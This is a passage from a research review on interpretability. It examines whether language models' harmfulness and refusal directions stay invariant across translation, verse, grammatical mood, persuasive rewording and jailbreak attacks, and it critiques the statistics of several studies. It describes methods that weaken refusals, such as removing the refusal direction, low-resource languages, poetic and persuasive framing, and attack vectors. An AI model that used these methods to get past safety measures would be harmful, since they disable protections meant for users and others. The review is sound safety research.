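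When the angles between harmfulness directions are this large, a test that finds invariance to style along one direction doesn't establish it along another. Suppose rewriting a request as verse shifts its activation by a vector of length 1, at right angles to one harmfulness direction. The score along that direction doesn't change, but the score along a second direction 73 degrees away can change by up to sin 73° ≈ 0.96.

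On the other hand, it is too easy to find some direction that is invariant. If b is a known style shift of length 1, one can subtract its component from a harmfulness direction v:

v′ = v − (v · b)b

The score along v′ stays constant under that shift and will usually still separate harmful from harmless requests, unless the harm effect lies mostly along b. With thousands of dimensions, one could construct such a direction for many styles at once. The direction is evidence of an invariant representation only if its score also stays constant in styles not used to construct it and interventions show that the model uses it.

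## Whether the representation survives translation

Researchers have studied translation more closely than any other change of wording. A translated request keeps its meaning but shares almost no tokens with the original, and parallel prompts exist in many languages. A harmfulness representation that is invariant to any change of wording should be invariant to translation.

### One refusal direction for many languages

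Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages with Google Translate. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who tested probes on cleaned prompts.) The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and two similar collections, the harmless ones from Alpaca. They called the dataset PolyRefuse. They first measured how often three models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language, shown here for five of the fourteen:

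| Compliance with harmful requests | English | German | Chinese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

They call a language "safety-aligned" if the model refuses harmful requests in it reliably, which rules out Yoruba.

They then computed a refusal direction from English prompts, using the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the reply. Removing it raised compliance substantially in every language and in models from four families. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also raised compliance, to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages. Adding a direction reduced compliance to almost nothing in most languages. In Yoruba, again the exception, adding the English direction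 lowered Gemma's compliance only from 58% to 28%.

This tests causal invariance, the strictest of the three grades, and refusal meets this standard well across the languages in which models already refuse. The result is weaker evidence about harmfulness because, as Wang and colleagues point out, models recognise harm before they refuse, so the refusal direction reflects a later step. A model could have one refusal mechanism for all languages and still recognise harm poorly in some of them.

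They suspect that recognition is the weak point. Harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate clusters in English but less distinct ones in other languages, and the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the clusters. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when each prompt is close to its own group and far from the other. In Llama it was 0.50 for English and 0.22–0.32 for the four other languages they tabulate. But poor clustering can't be the whole reason the model complies more in some languages, because Yoruba scored 0.32 and German only 0.22, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

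### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language after she removed the refusal direction computed from one of the languages.

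| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The transfer is asymmetric. The English direction affects all four languages, while the Bashkir direction has almost no effect on English. The high figures at the bottom right mean little, because the model complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik anyway. To correct for this, Ivanova divides the rise in compliance by the largest rise that was possible:

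Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

For the Tajik direction on Tajik prompts, Δ is 0. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir prompts it is −1.30, because compliance went down.

In her results, removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and also raised it in English (Δ = 0.30). These figures suggest that the Tajik direction reliably changes refusal in at least some languages, though she concludes that neither it nor the Bashkir direction does so in any. The Tajik direction seems to contain a weaker version of the refusal signal that the other languages share.

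One explanation for the asymmetry is that a model that refuses almost nothing in a language gives the same kind of reply to harmful and harmless requests. The difference between their mean activations just before the reply then contains little refusal signal, which makes the refusal direction hard to extract. This doesn't tell us whether the model recognises harm in that language. Poor translations may also have contributed. Ivanova checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about Bashkir.

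Adding the English direction gives mixed results in such languages. In her experiment, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, raised each activation's score along the English direction v to a minimum value α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·v) v

In Llama 3.1 70B, this increased refusals of harmful requests by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a language of north-central Nigeria. In Llama 3 8B, the model also refused nearly all harmless requests. This can happen because the formula gives every request that started below α the same score, harmless or not. A manual check of 128 replies found that in the 7B and 8B models, most apparent refusals were remarks about not knowing the language well.

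In Arabic, refusals fell instead of rising, by 20 points in Llama 3.1 70B and 10 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Faruna reports failure in Arabic for every model. But one of the paper's tables lists a 21-point rise for Llama 3 8B from a baseline of 90%, which would exceed 100%, so the Arabic results need repeating.

### Ranking preserved, threshold lost

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and asked whether models fail to recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages, or recognise them but fail to refuse. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten languages had more than 1%, seven had between 0.1% and 1%, and six had less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). On average, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the first group, 78.9% in the second and 43.9% in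 the third.

The harmfulness direction from the high-resource languages still ranked requests well in the low-resource languages, though harmful requests scored lower there.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 3 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A threshold of 1.5 catches 93% of the harmful requests. If such a shift lowers every score by 1.5, the AUROC is still 0.98 because the order hasn't changed, but the same threshold catches only 50%. The scores then have ranking invariance without threshold invariance, and the fall in the hit rate is close to the fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues observed.

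But refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones. A uniform shift would have lowered them, so it can't be the full explanation. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals there depended little on whether a request was harmful.

To test whether the signal is still usable, they trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages. They added the harmfulness direction when the classifier labelled a request harmful and removed it otherwise. The table shows selectivity, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

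| Selectivity (percentage points) | Unmodified model | Classifier from high-resource languages | With 32 examples per class from the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The full method raised average selectivity from 34.0 to 54.5 points, closing roughly two fifths of the gap with high-resource languages, where selectivity was about 87.

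A lost threshold explains only part of this. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came before the classifier had any examples in the target language, so it must be due mainly to the steering. Llama fits the threshold explanation best, since the classifier made results worse until it had target-language examples. Those examples also helped train the classifier, but a separate test kept the direction fixed and used target-language examples only to choose the threshold. In that test, one or two examples per class were often enough to improve classification.

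### A tenth of the English signal

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They machine-translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each question with local idioms and references.

Let r_en be the difference between the harmful and harmless means in English, and r_ℓ the same difference in another language. The share of the English signal that the other language retains is

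R = (r_ℓ · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

R is the gap between average harmful and average harmless scores in a given language, divided by the same gap in English. At layer 16, R was below 10% for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. For the literal translations, R was negative in six of the twelve tabulated combinations, including Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5.

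Scores can still separate harmful from harmless requests well when R is small, if they also vary less in the other language. If they vary as much as in English, an R of 10% shrinks a gap of five standard deviations to half a standard deviation, and the AUROC is about 0.64. A negative R is worse, because harmful requests then score lower on average than harmless ones. A negative R is also hard to reconcile with the AUROCs that Aziz and colleagues found for the same two languages in a Qwen2.5 model.

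The two groups used different directions. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, which averages out much of what is peculiar to English, while Oppong and colleagues used English alone. Aziz and colleagues also picked the layer in each model where removing the direction had the most effect, and their harmful prompts were mostly instructions rather than questions. Applying each group's direction to the other's prompts would show which of these differences matters.

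The localised versions show the effect of changing the wording within one language. They changed R by at most 3.2 percentage points, but in most cases there was hardly any signal left that localising could remove. The only informative case is Swahili in Llama, where R was 27.3% for the literal versions and 27.7% for the localised ones.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Balani and Panda object that Aziz and colleagues obtained their AUROCs using easy negatives. The drop in Swahili described earlier comes from a test of nine languages. Its easy condition used AdvBench and Alpaca, and its hard condition used the harmful and harmless halves of XSTest.

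| Language | AUROC, easy (Qwen) | AUROC, hard (Qwen) | Drop in Qwen2.5 7B | Drop in Aya-Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.005 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
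| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 0.173 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 | 0.365 |

In Qwen, the mean drop was 0.017 for the three high-resource languages (French, Spanish and Mandarin), 0.042 for the next three and 0.276 for the low-resource ones. For Amharic, the 95% confidence interval of the hard AUROC is 0.496 to 0.601, so the probe may have performed no better than chance.

Bad translations could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English and measured how many character sequences the results shared with the originals. On a scale from 0 to 100, Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, yet the drop was 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. When they controlled for this measure across all nine languages, resource level still correlated with the drop, at 0.70 in Qwen and 0.71 in Aya.

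With only nine languages, that correlation is fragile. The reported p-values of 0.038 and 0.032 appear to have been calculated without counting the control variable in the degrees of freedom. Counting it gives about 0.056 and 0.049. When Balani and Panda also controlled for the number of tokens per English word, the correlations fell to 0.28 and 0.42 and were no longer significant. Splitting words into many tokens might weaken the harm signal, but Hindi needs slightly more tokens per word than Amharic in Qwen and lost far less of the signal. These data can't separate the two explanations.

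Back-translation can also miss the errors that matter most here, in which a prompt loses its harmless meaning. Many of XSTest's harmless prompts depend on a word with two meanings, like "kill" in the question about a Python process. A translator may choose the word for killing a person, which translates back to "kill", so the prompt passes the check. Such errors would hurt the hard condition much more than the easy one, and they are probably more common in low-resource languages.

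The comparison is flawed because the two conditions differ in more than how surface form relates to meaning, which Balani and Panda describe as the only difference. The harmful prompts also change, from AdvBench to XSTest, and each condition has its own probe, read at its own layer. Some of the drop could come from XSTest's harmful prompts being harder to recognise in translation. Using the same harmful prompts in both conditions and changing only the harmless ones would settle this.

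Balani and Panda's description of XSTest's harmful prompts as safe matters less. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts and 200 clearly unsafe counterparts made by small edits, and its code repository also marks the contrast prompts as unsafe. Since the numbers match, Balani and Panda probably used the right prompts and described them wrongly. Even if they had swapped the labels throughout, the AUROCs would be the same, because the probes would have been trained on swapped labels in English and tested on swapped labels in the other languages.

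Balani and Panda conclude from the drop that the harmfulness representation itself degrades, but they never trained a probe on a low-resource language. The activations for Amharic might separate harmful from harmless requests along a different direction. If so, the drop would still be evidence against invariance, because the English direction doesn't transfer, but it wouldn't show that the model can't detect harm in Amharic.

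### Does the model understand the request?

Both sides of this dispute tend to assume that the model has understood the translated request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested that assumption by showing ten models harmful requests in seven languages and asking them to summarize the user's goal in English. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% when it was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. In those four languages, the larger and commercial models identified 60.1% to 94.7%.

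Partial understanding could explain why the results with easy and hard negatives differ so much. A model that recognises a few words, such as the one for "bomb", can distinguish an AdvBench request from an everyday instruction without identifying what the user wants. It will have difficulty with XSTest, where a small edit separates a harmful prompt from a harmless one. It might also give harmful requests lower scores, because it has recognised less of them. This is a conjecture, since the comprehension test and the probe experiments used different prompts, but it doesn't require a broken link to refusal or a separate harm representation for each language.

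Poor output quality also affects how to interpret refusal rates, because the automatic judge that Aziz and colleagues used counted garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals. In Amharic, Qwen did not refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests even though the classifier had flagged them and the researchers had added the harmfulness direction. Some of those replies may be bad Amharic, so the figure may overstate how often the model failed to act on the harmfulness signal. In the smaller models that Nawal and colleagues tested, an estimated 8.2% of replies to English requests were unusable, compared with 22.0% in the four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed near 25%, while harmful replies fell from 64.3% to 52.7%.

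Poor comprehension can't explain everything, however. In their main experiment, Nawal and colleagues gave each model a harmful request and the address of a web page that would help with it. Four commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of English requests and 70.9% of requests in the lower-resource languages. After fetching it, they also gave harmful replies more often in those languages (60.7%, compared with 46.5% in English). These models understood most of the requests, so something else must have weakened their refusals. Mistranslation is an unlikely cause, at least in Igbo. When the researchers kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest automated translation check, the rise in fetching across all ten models was still 23.3 percentage points, compared with 27.5 for the full set.

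Results from the smaller models support the same conclusion. When they understood the request, these models gave harmful replies about as often in lower-resource languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%), excluding copyright requests. But the comprehension test may underestimate how much they understood, because a model can understand a request and still summarise it badly, and no native speaker checked the translations.

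### Safety features and language features

Language, like style, can shift scores only if it has a component along the harmfulness direction. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for this overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B by decomposing their activations into features. For each of eight languages, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best identified the language. They measured the cosine similarity between each harm feature and the closest language feature.

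In the later layers, the average similarity was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, so harm features there partly carry information about language. In Gemma, most values were around 0.1. Because of this overlap, changing harm features can also change the language of the reply. One intervention, at a single layer, switched off the Vietnamese features linked to harmless replies and replaced those linked to harmful replies with their Chinese counterparts. Harmful replies became slightly less common in all three models, but the share of text in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points in Qwen, where the Vietnamese and Chinese features were very similar, by 5 in Gemma and by less than 1 in Llama. Using only safety features at right angles to the language features kept the replies in Vietnamese but improved safety less.

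Upadhyaya and Sikdar took all their requests from a set of potentially harmful questions and labelled each one by whether the model's reply was harmful. Their harm features therefore predict when a model will comply, which may have little to do with how harmful the model represents the request as being. Their eight languages also include none of the six in which Aziz and colleagues found the largest failures. Gemma, the model with the least overlap, did refuse a larger share of harmful requests in those six languages (70.3%) than Qwen (28.8%) or Llama (32.5%). But its harmfulness scores also shifted downward, so this kind of overlap is at most part of the explanation for the failures.

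### How far the evidence supports each view

The view that models recognise harm but don't always act on it is well supported in high-resource languages. In French and Spanish, a probe trained on English separated XSTest's harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The evidence is much weaker for low-resource languages, where the good results come from tests whose harmless prompts were easy to tell from harmful ones, and the models may not have understood the requests. The commercial models provide the best evidence that poor comprehension isn't the only problem, but without their activations, researchers can't tell whether the models fail to recognise harm or fail to act on it.

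The probes work too well in Mandarin and Arabic to depend on particular English words, which also rules out the simplest form of the view that they detect typical wording. They could still depend on topic, which translation preserves. XSTest is a limited test of this because its contrasting prompts share words more than topics. For example, a question about killing a process and one about killing a person share the word "kill" but not a topic. Translating the same-topic pairs that Schwarz wrote in English would be a better test.

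Languages in which a model reliably refuses seem to share one refusal direction, or to have directions similar enough to replace one another, but the English harmfulness direction appears to be partly specific to English. In Qwen and Gemma, Aziz and colleagues reduced refusals more by removing the direction pooled from ten languages than by removing the English one, and a classifier that used ten directions usually did better on low-resource languages than one that used a single direction.

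## Whether it survives changes of style, genre and framing

A harmful request in English can differ greatly from the prompts researchers use to compute a harmfulness direction. Verse is the best-known example, but studies of verse have measured how models reply, not how harmful they represent the request to be. Researchers have measured the harmfulness score for other changes, such as grammar, slang and persuasive argument.

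### Verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues found that putting harmful requests into verse raised the average rate of unsafe replies across 25 models from 8.08% to 43.07% (*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, 2025).

It is unclear whether newer models still show this. The closest later test, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), covers 31 models and several other literary rewritings, but not verse. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.84% with the original prompts to about 55% with the rewritten ones. The rewritten prompts also gave the model an additional task, so style alone may not explain the rise.

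In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of one model, Qwen3-14B. They gave it 1,197 harmful prose prompts and 1,200 verse versions. It replied unsafely to 10.44% of the prose prompts and 46.92% of the poems.

They then examined the model's attention weights, which record how strongly it draws on each earlier token as it computes the next. For the first 50 tokens of each reply, they measured attention to six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. They averaged these measurements over three phases of the reply and four groups of layers, which gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers per prompt. Linear classifiers trained on these numbers had the following results:

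| What the classifier predicts | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| Safe or unsafe reply to a prose prompt | 67.3% | 0.709 |
| Safe or unsafe reply to a poem | 65.8% | 0.722 |

Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model recognises poetic form, but that it processes poems largely independently of how it detects harmful content. The first claim is well supported, though not surprising, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose and attention to punctuation was the strongest clue. The second doesn't follow from the data. Every prompt was harmful, so the classifiers couldn't be trained to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They predicted the model's behaviour, specifically whether its reply would be safe. The results in this table could come from a model that recognised the harm in every poem or in none of them.

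Attention weights also show only where a model takes information from, not what it writes into the residual stream, where researchers read harmfulness scores. Sorokoletova and colleagues list among their limitations that they studied only attention and only one model.

In a smaller experiment with 30 pairs of prompts, adding or removing a single poetic device changed the safety label of about 16% of replies. The researchers attribute the effect of verse to accumulated irregularities in style and vocabulary. Verse therefore changes several things at once, so a shift in the harmfulness score alone would not show which change caused it.

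### Grammatical form

Turning a command into a question changes it far less than turning it into a poem, because most of the content words stay the same. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into eight grammatical forms that differ in mood, tense or voice. They gave each harmful request to 16 models ten times and measured the share of requests that each model answered harmfully at least once. For the form where each model did worst, this share was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for commands.

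To test whether the models still represented the requests as harmful, they used a detector similar to Latent Guard, except that it averaged activations over all tokens. They trained it only on commands and tested it on new requests in all eight forms. Its accuracy was close to 70% in every form with the same threshold, so the result is evidence about threshold invariance as well as ranking.

However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Guessing would score 50%, so the detector's score is steady but poor. A single test split contains 60 prompts per form, which gives a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points. Klerings and colleagues don't report a text baseline, and a classifier that counts words might do equally well in every form, since the words barely change.

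The training data may explain why the accuracy was so steady. Both the harmful and the harmless examples were commands, so grammatical mood could not separate them. Wang and colleagues instead trained probes on harmful questions and everyday instructions, which differ in grammatical mood, and those probes failed on harmful prompts phrased as instructions.

Klerings and colleagues then looked for the cause of the missing refusals in Gemma 2 2B. They defined a refusal signal R as the projection of the last token's activation at layer 15 on the refusal direction. For features in layers 1 to 5, they calculated

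gᵢ = dᵢ · ∇R

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and ∇R describes how R responds to a small change in each component of the earlier activation. A large gᵢ means that strengthening the feature would increase the refusal signal. They kept only features that were more active in commands than in another grammatical form, and measured this on separate, ordinary texts so that harmful content would not influence the selection.

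One of these features, in layer 5, has an automatically generated label that describes imperative verbs and commands. The model had answered 97 harmful requests written in the seven other forms, but it refused all 97 when the researchers strengthened this feature. Strengthening random features by the same amount produced refusals in about 18% of cases. Weakening the command feature had a much smaller effect on harmful commands, suppressing refusal in 23% of cases and producing harmful answers in only 8%. In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening features related to instructions turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals.

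The feature's effect on refusal depends on content. It made Gemma refuse 49% to 66% of the harmless requests that the model had previously answered, and these requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones. In a separate test, three larger models refused at most 1% of everyday commands. Klerings and colleagues infer that refusal depends on a combination of harmful content and grammatical form.

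That is a reasonable reading, but the researchers did not measure the harmfulness score after strengthening the feature, so the feature might act on refusal directly or might first make the request look more harmful. Only the first possibility fits their claim that recognition stays intact while refusal fails.

Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that all the forms activate the same representation. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent activations when it processes harmful content. In two models trained this way, harmful requests phrased as commands reliably triggered the defence, while those in other grammatical forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. If all the forms activated the same harm representation equally strongly, they should all have triggered the defence.

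### Surface rewording and persuasion

Mishra and colleagues provide the most thorough test of rewording. They compared 38 readers in 15 models, where each reader combines a scoring method, a training set and a token position. Of their 2,248 reworded requests, 1,712 are harmful ones reworded with surface changes, a persuasive argument or a disguise typical of attacks. The other 536 are harmless but either have the same kind of disguise or contain a word or two that sounds violent or criminal.

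Every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on plain requests from the same sources as the training data, but results were much lower on the reworded requests. The table gives medians over the 15 models for detectors that read activations at the last instruction token and for several alternatives.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, original training data | 0.62 | 22.5% |
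| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 32.7% |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

For the last column, the researchers held false alarms constant within each model by setting every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded requests.

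The linear probe does better than word counts but no better overall than classifiers that use sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that places sentences with similar meanings near each other. The signal the probe uses at the end of a request is therefore about as robust to rewording as a general representation of the request's meaning. Latent Guard is worse than word counts in every model, and training it on 2,000 examples per class raises its AUROC only from 0.62 to 0.65.

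Surface changes and persuasion had different effects, which the overall figures don't show. Mishra and colleagues measured each effect by how much AUROC fell when they replaced the original harmful requests with reworded versions and kept the same plain harmless requests for comparison. For surface changes such as slang, dialect and misspelling, Latent Guard's AUROC fell by 0.08 with 100 training examples per class and by 0.02 with 2,000. Most harmful requests with surface changes still scored above the plain harmless ones, though their scores may have shifted.

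Persuasive framing reduced Latent Guard's performance by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model. More training data did not remove this loss, but using a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples per class did. On framed requests, the probe's AUROC was also 0.11 higher than that of a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, and the probe was clearly better in all 15 models. This is the best evidence in the study that activations contain information about harm that a general representation of the text lacks.

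The probe reads this information along a different direction from the one Latent Guard uses. With Latent Guard's original 200 examples, the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.999 with the difference between the harmful and harmless means. With 2,000 examples per class, the cosine is 0.32, an angle of about 71 degrees. Reading a single layer instead of averaging over all of them raises AUROC from 0.65 to 0.741, even with the mean-difference direction. Learning a new direction raises it to 0.806. This supports the view that there is no single harmfulness direction, since directions in the same models and at the same token differ in whether they are robust to persuasion.

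However, none of the 536 harmless requests contains a persuasive argument, so a probe that classified any persuasive request as harmful would score just as well. Ruling this out would require harmless requests inside similar arguments. The labels are also debatable, because each framed request keeps the label of its original even if the stated purpose changes what the user is asking for.

### Why the threshold decides whether the signal seems to survive

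The models refused 65% of the harmful requests with surface changes, but only 5% of those with a persuasive argument. Detectors at the last instruction token caught fewer requests than the models refused in the first group, and more in the second. At each model's own false-alarm rate, most detectors caught between 30% and 62% of the requests with surface changes, and the best caught 26% of those with a persuasive argument. This supports Zhao and colleagues' argument that the activations contain a signal the model fails to act on, but at this threshold even the best detector misses about three quarters of the harmful requests that use persuasion.

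A more lenient threshold makes the signal look much stronger. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on plain harmless requests, the linear probe flagged 72% of the framed harmful requests that the models had answered. This reproduces the finding that a harm signal survives when models fail to refuse. But at the same threshold, the probe also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests, although the models refused only 4.5% of them. Much of the disagreement over whether the signal survives comes from using different harmless requests to set the threshold.

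No rewording reduced the AUROC of Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, by more than 0.03. But of the requests it flagged in their plain version, it flagged only 11% with a persuasive argument added. The argument lowered most of their scores below the flagging threshold, but the scores mostly stayed above those of harmless requests.

The disguised requests allow a fairer comparison because the harmful and harmless ones have the same kind of disguise. Latent Guard's errors at its published threshold differ greatly between models. The last column is an estimate from the two error rates, assuming that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

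| Model or detector | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard in Qwen3 32B | 80% | 3% | 0.77 |
| Latent Guard in Llama 3 8B | 58% | 36% | 0.54 |
| Latent Guard in Gemma 3 12B | 11% | 79% | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 43% | 7% | 0.88 |

Under that assumption,

AUROC = Φ((z_H − z_F) / √2)

where z_H and z_F are the normal quantiles of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In Qwen3 32B, most disguised requests of both kinds fall below the threshold. In Gemma 3 12B, most of both kinds lie above it. The same disguises thus seem to shift scores in opposite directions in different models, so no universal correction would work. In Qwen3 32B, a new threshold could help somewhat. In Llama 3 8B it could not, because Latent Guard barely ranks the harmful requests above the harmless ones.

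A threshold chosen using one kind of harmless request can also wrongly flag another kind. Mishra and colleagues set a threshold using only the harmless requests with alarming words. The linear probe, trained on 2,000 examples per class, then caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusal did. But it also flagged 59% of the disguised harmless requests, while the models refused 4% of them.

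### Scores that follow the model's own decision

A detector could handle rewording well because it predicts whether the model will refuse. The cross-model disagreement test described earlier checks for this. Its statistic Π is 0 when the models share a score and positive when each model's score follows its own refusals.

On the reworded requests, Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.05 at the last instruction token and 0.42 at the last template token. All 19 readers scored between 0.05 and 0.15 at the instruction token, including four built to detect refusal. Those four reached 0.44 to 0.48 at the template token. The instruction token therefore carries little information about a particular model's decision, however one reads it.

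Another check compares requests that other models refuse equally often. At the instruction token, a one-standard-deviation increase in Latent Guard's score was associated with 2.4 times the odds of refusal. Controlling for how many other models refused the request reduced this to 1.15 times. Most of the apparent link between the score and refusal came from features of the request that make models in general refuse it. Neither check can rule out a plan to refuse that all the models share.

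At the template token, Latent Guard caught 43.9% of harmful reworded requests, compared with 32.1% for refusal at the same false-alarm rate. If p is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, the gain is

Δ = −p(1 − h_ref) + (1 − p)h_ans

where h_ref and h_ans are the shares the detector flags among refused and answered harmful requests. With the median values of 0.32, 0.94 and 0.18, the detector loses about 0.02 by missing refused requests and gains about 0.12 by flagging answered ones. (Medians of separate quantities don't combine exactly, and the actual median gain was 0.074.)

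The whole gain thus comes from requests labelled as answered. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies that this rule classed as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Much of the gain from the template-token score may therefore come from refusals mislabelled as answers.

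Every reader with Π of at least 0.25 caught more than refusal did, but none with Π of 0.18 or less had a clear overall advantage. More labelled examples made the probes at the template token less dependent on the model's decision, but also worse at detection. On mixed reworded requests, therefore, no tested reader was both independent of refusal and clearly better than it.

Mishra and colleagues also found a problem with the evidence from Zhao and colleagues' four-group experiment. To sort requests for the instruction-token comparison, that experiment ran the models without the template tokens that normally follow the request. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this in 18 models, refusals fell mainly because replies became incoherent. In Llama 3 8B, the number of harmful requests the model seemed to accept rose from 39 to 226, while the share of these it actually complied with fell from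 88% to 10%. Many of the apparent acceptances may therefore not have been decisions to help. The cross-model test avoids this problem because it uses the full template.

### Attacks that lower the harmfulness signal

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that successful attacks usually lower the harmfulness signal. If models recognised harm in any wording, these attacks should leave the signal largely intact. The study covered 26 types of attack on 352 harmful requests, mainly in four older models that are easy to attack (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B).

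For each harmful request, they had ChatGPT write a harmless one with most of the same words and a similar sentence structure. The average difference in activations between the two gave them a harmfulness direction that should reflect topic and phrasing less than one based on AdvBench and Alpaca. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activation at the end of each request. For most models, the similarity was clearly lower with a successful attack than without one. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

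The size of the reduction in the harmfulness signal did not predict how often an attack succeeded. One of the two attack types with the largest reductions involved poems, yet it succeeded only 30% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. Another type reduced the signal less but succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen1.5 14B. Lowering the harmfulness signal seems to be one way attacks work, but not the only one.

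An intervention by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery supports this. For each type of attack, they averaged the change in activation between the plain request and the version with the attack. Subtracting this "attack vector" during processing largely restored refusals, even for other types of attack. Most of the vectors pointed partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting them also restored some of the harmfulness signal. They then removed the component along the harmfulness direction from each vector and repeated the test. The table shows how many previously successful attacks still worked.

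| Model | Subtracting attack vectors | Without the harmfulness component | Subtracting a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

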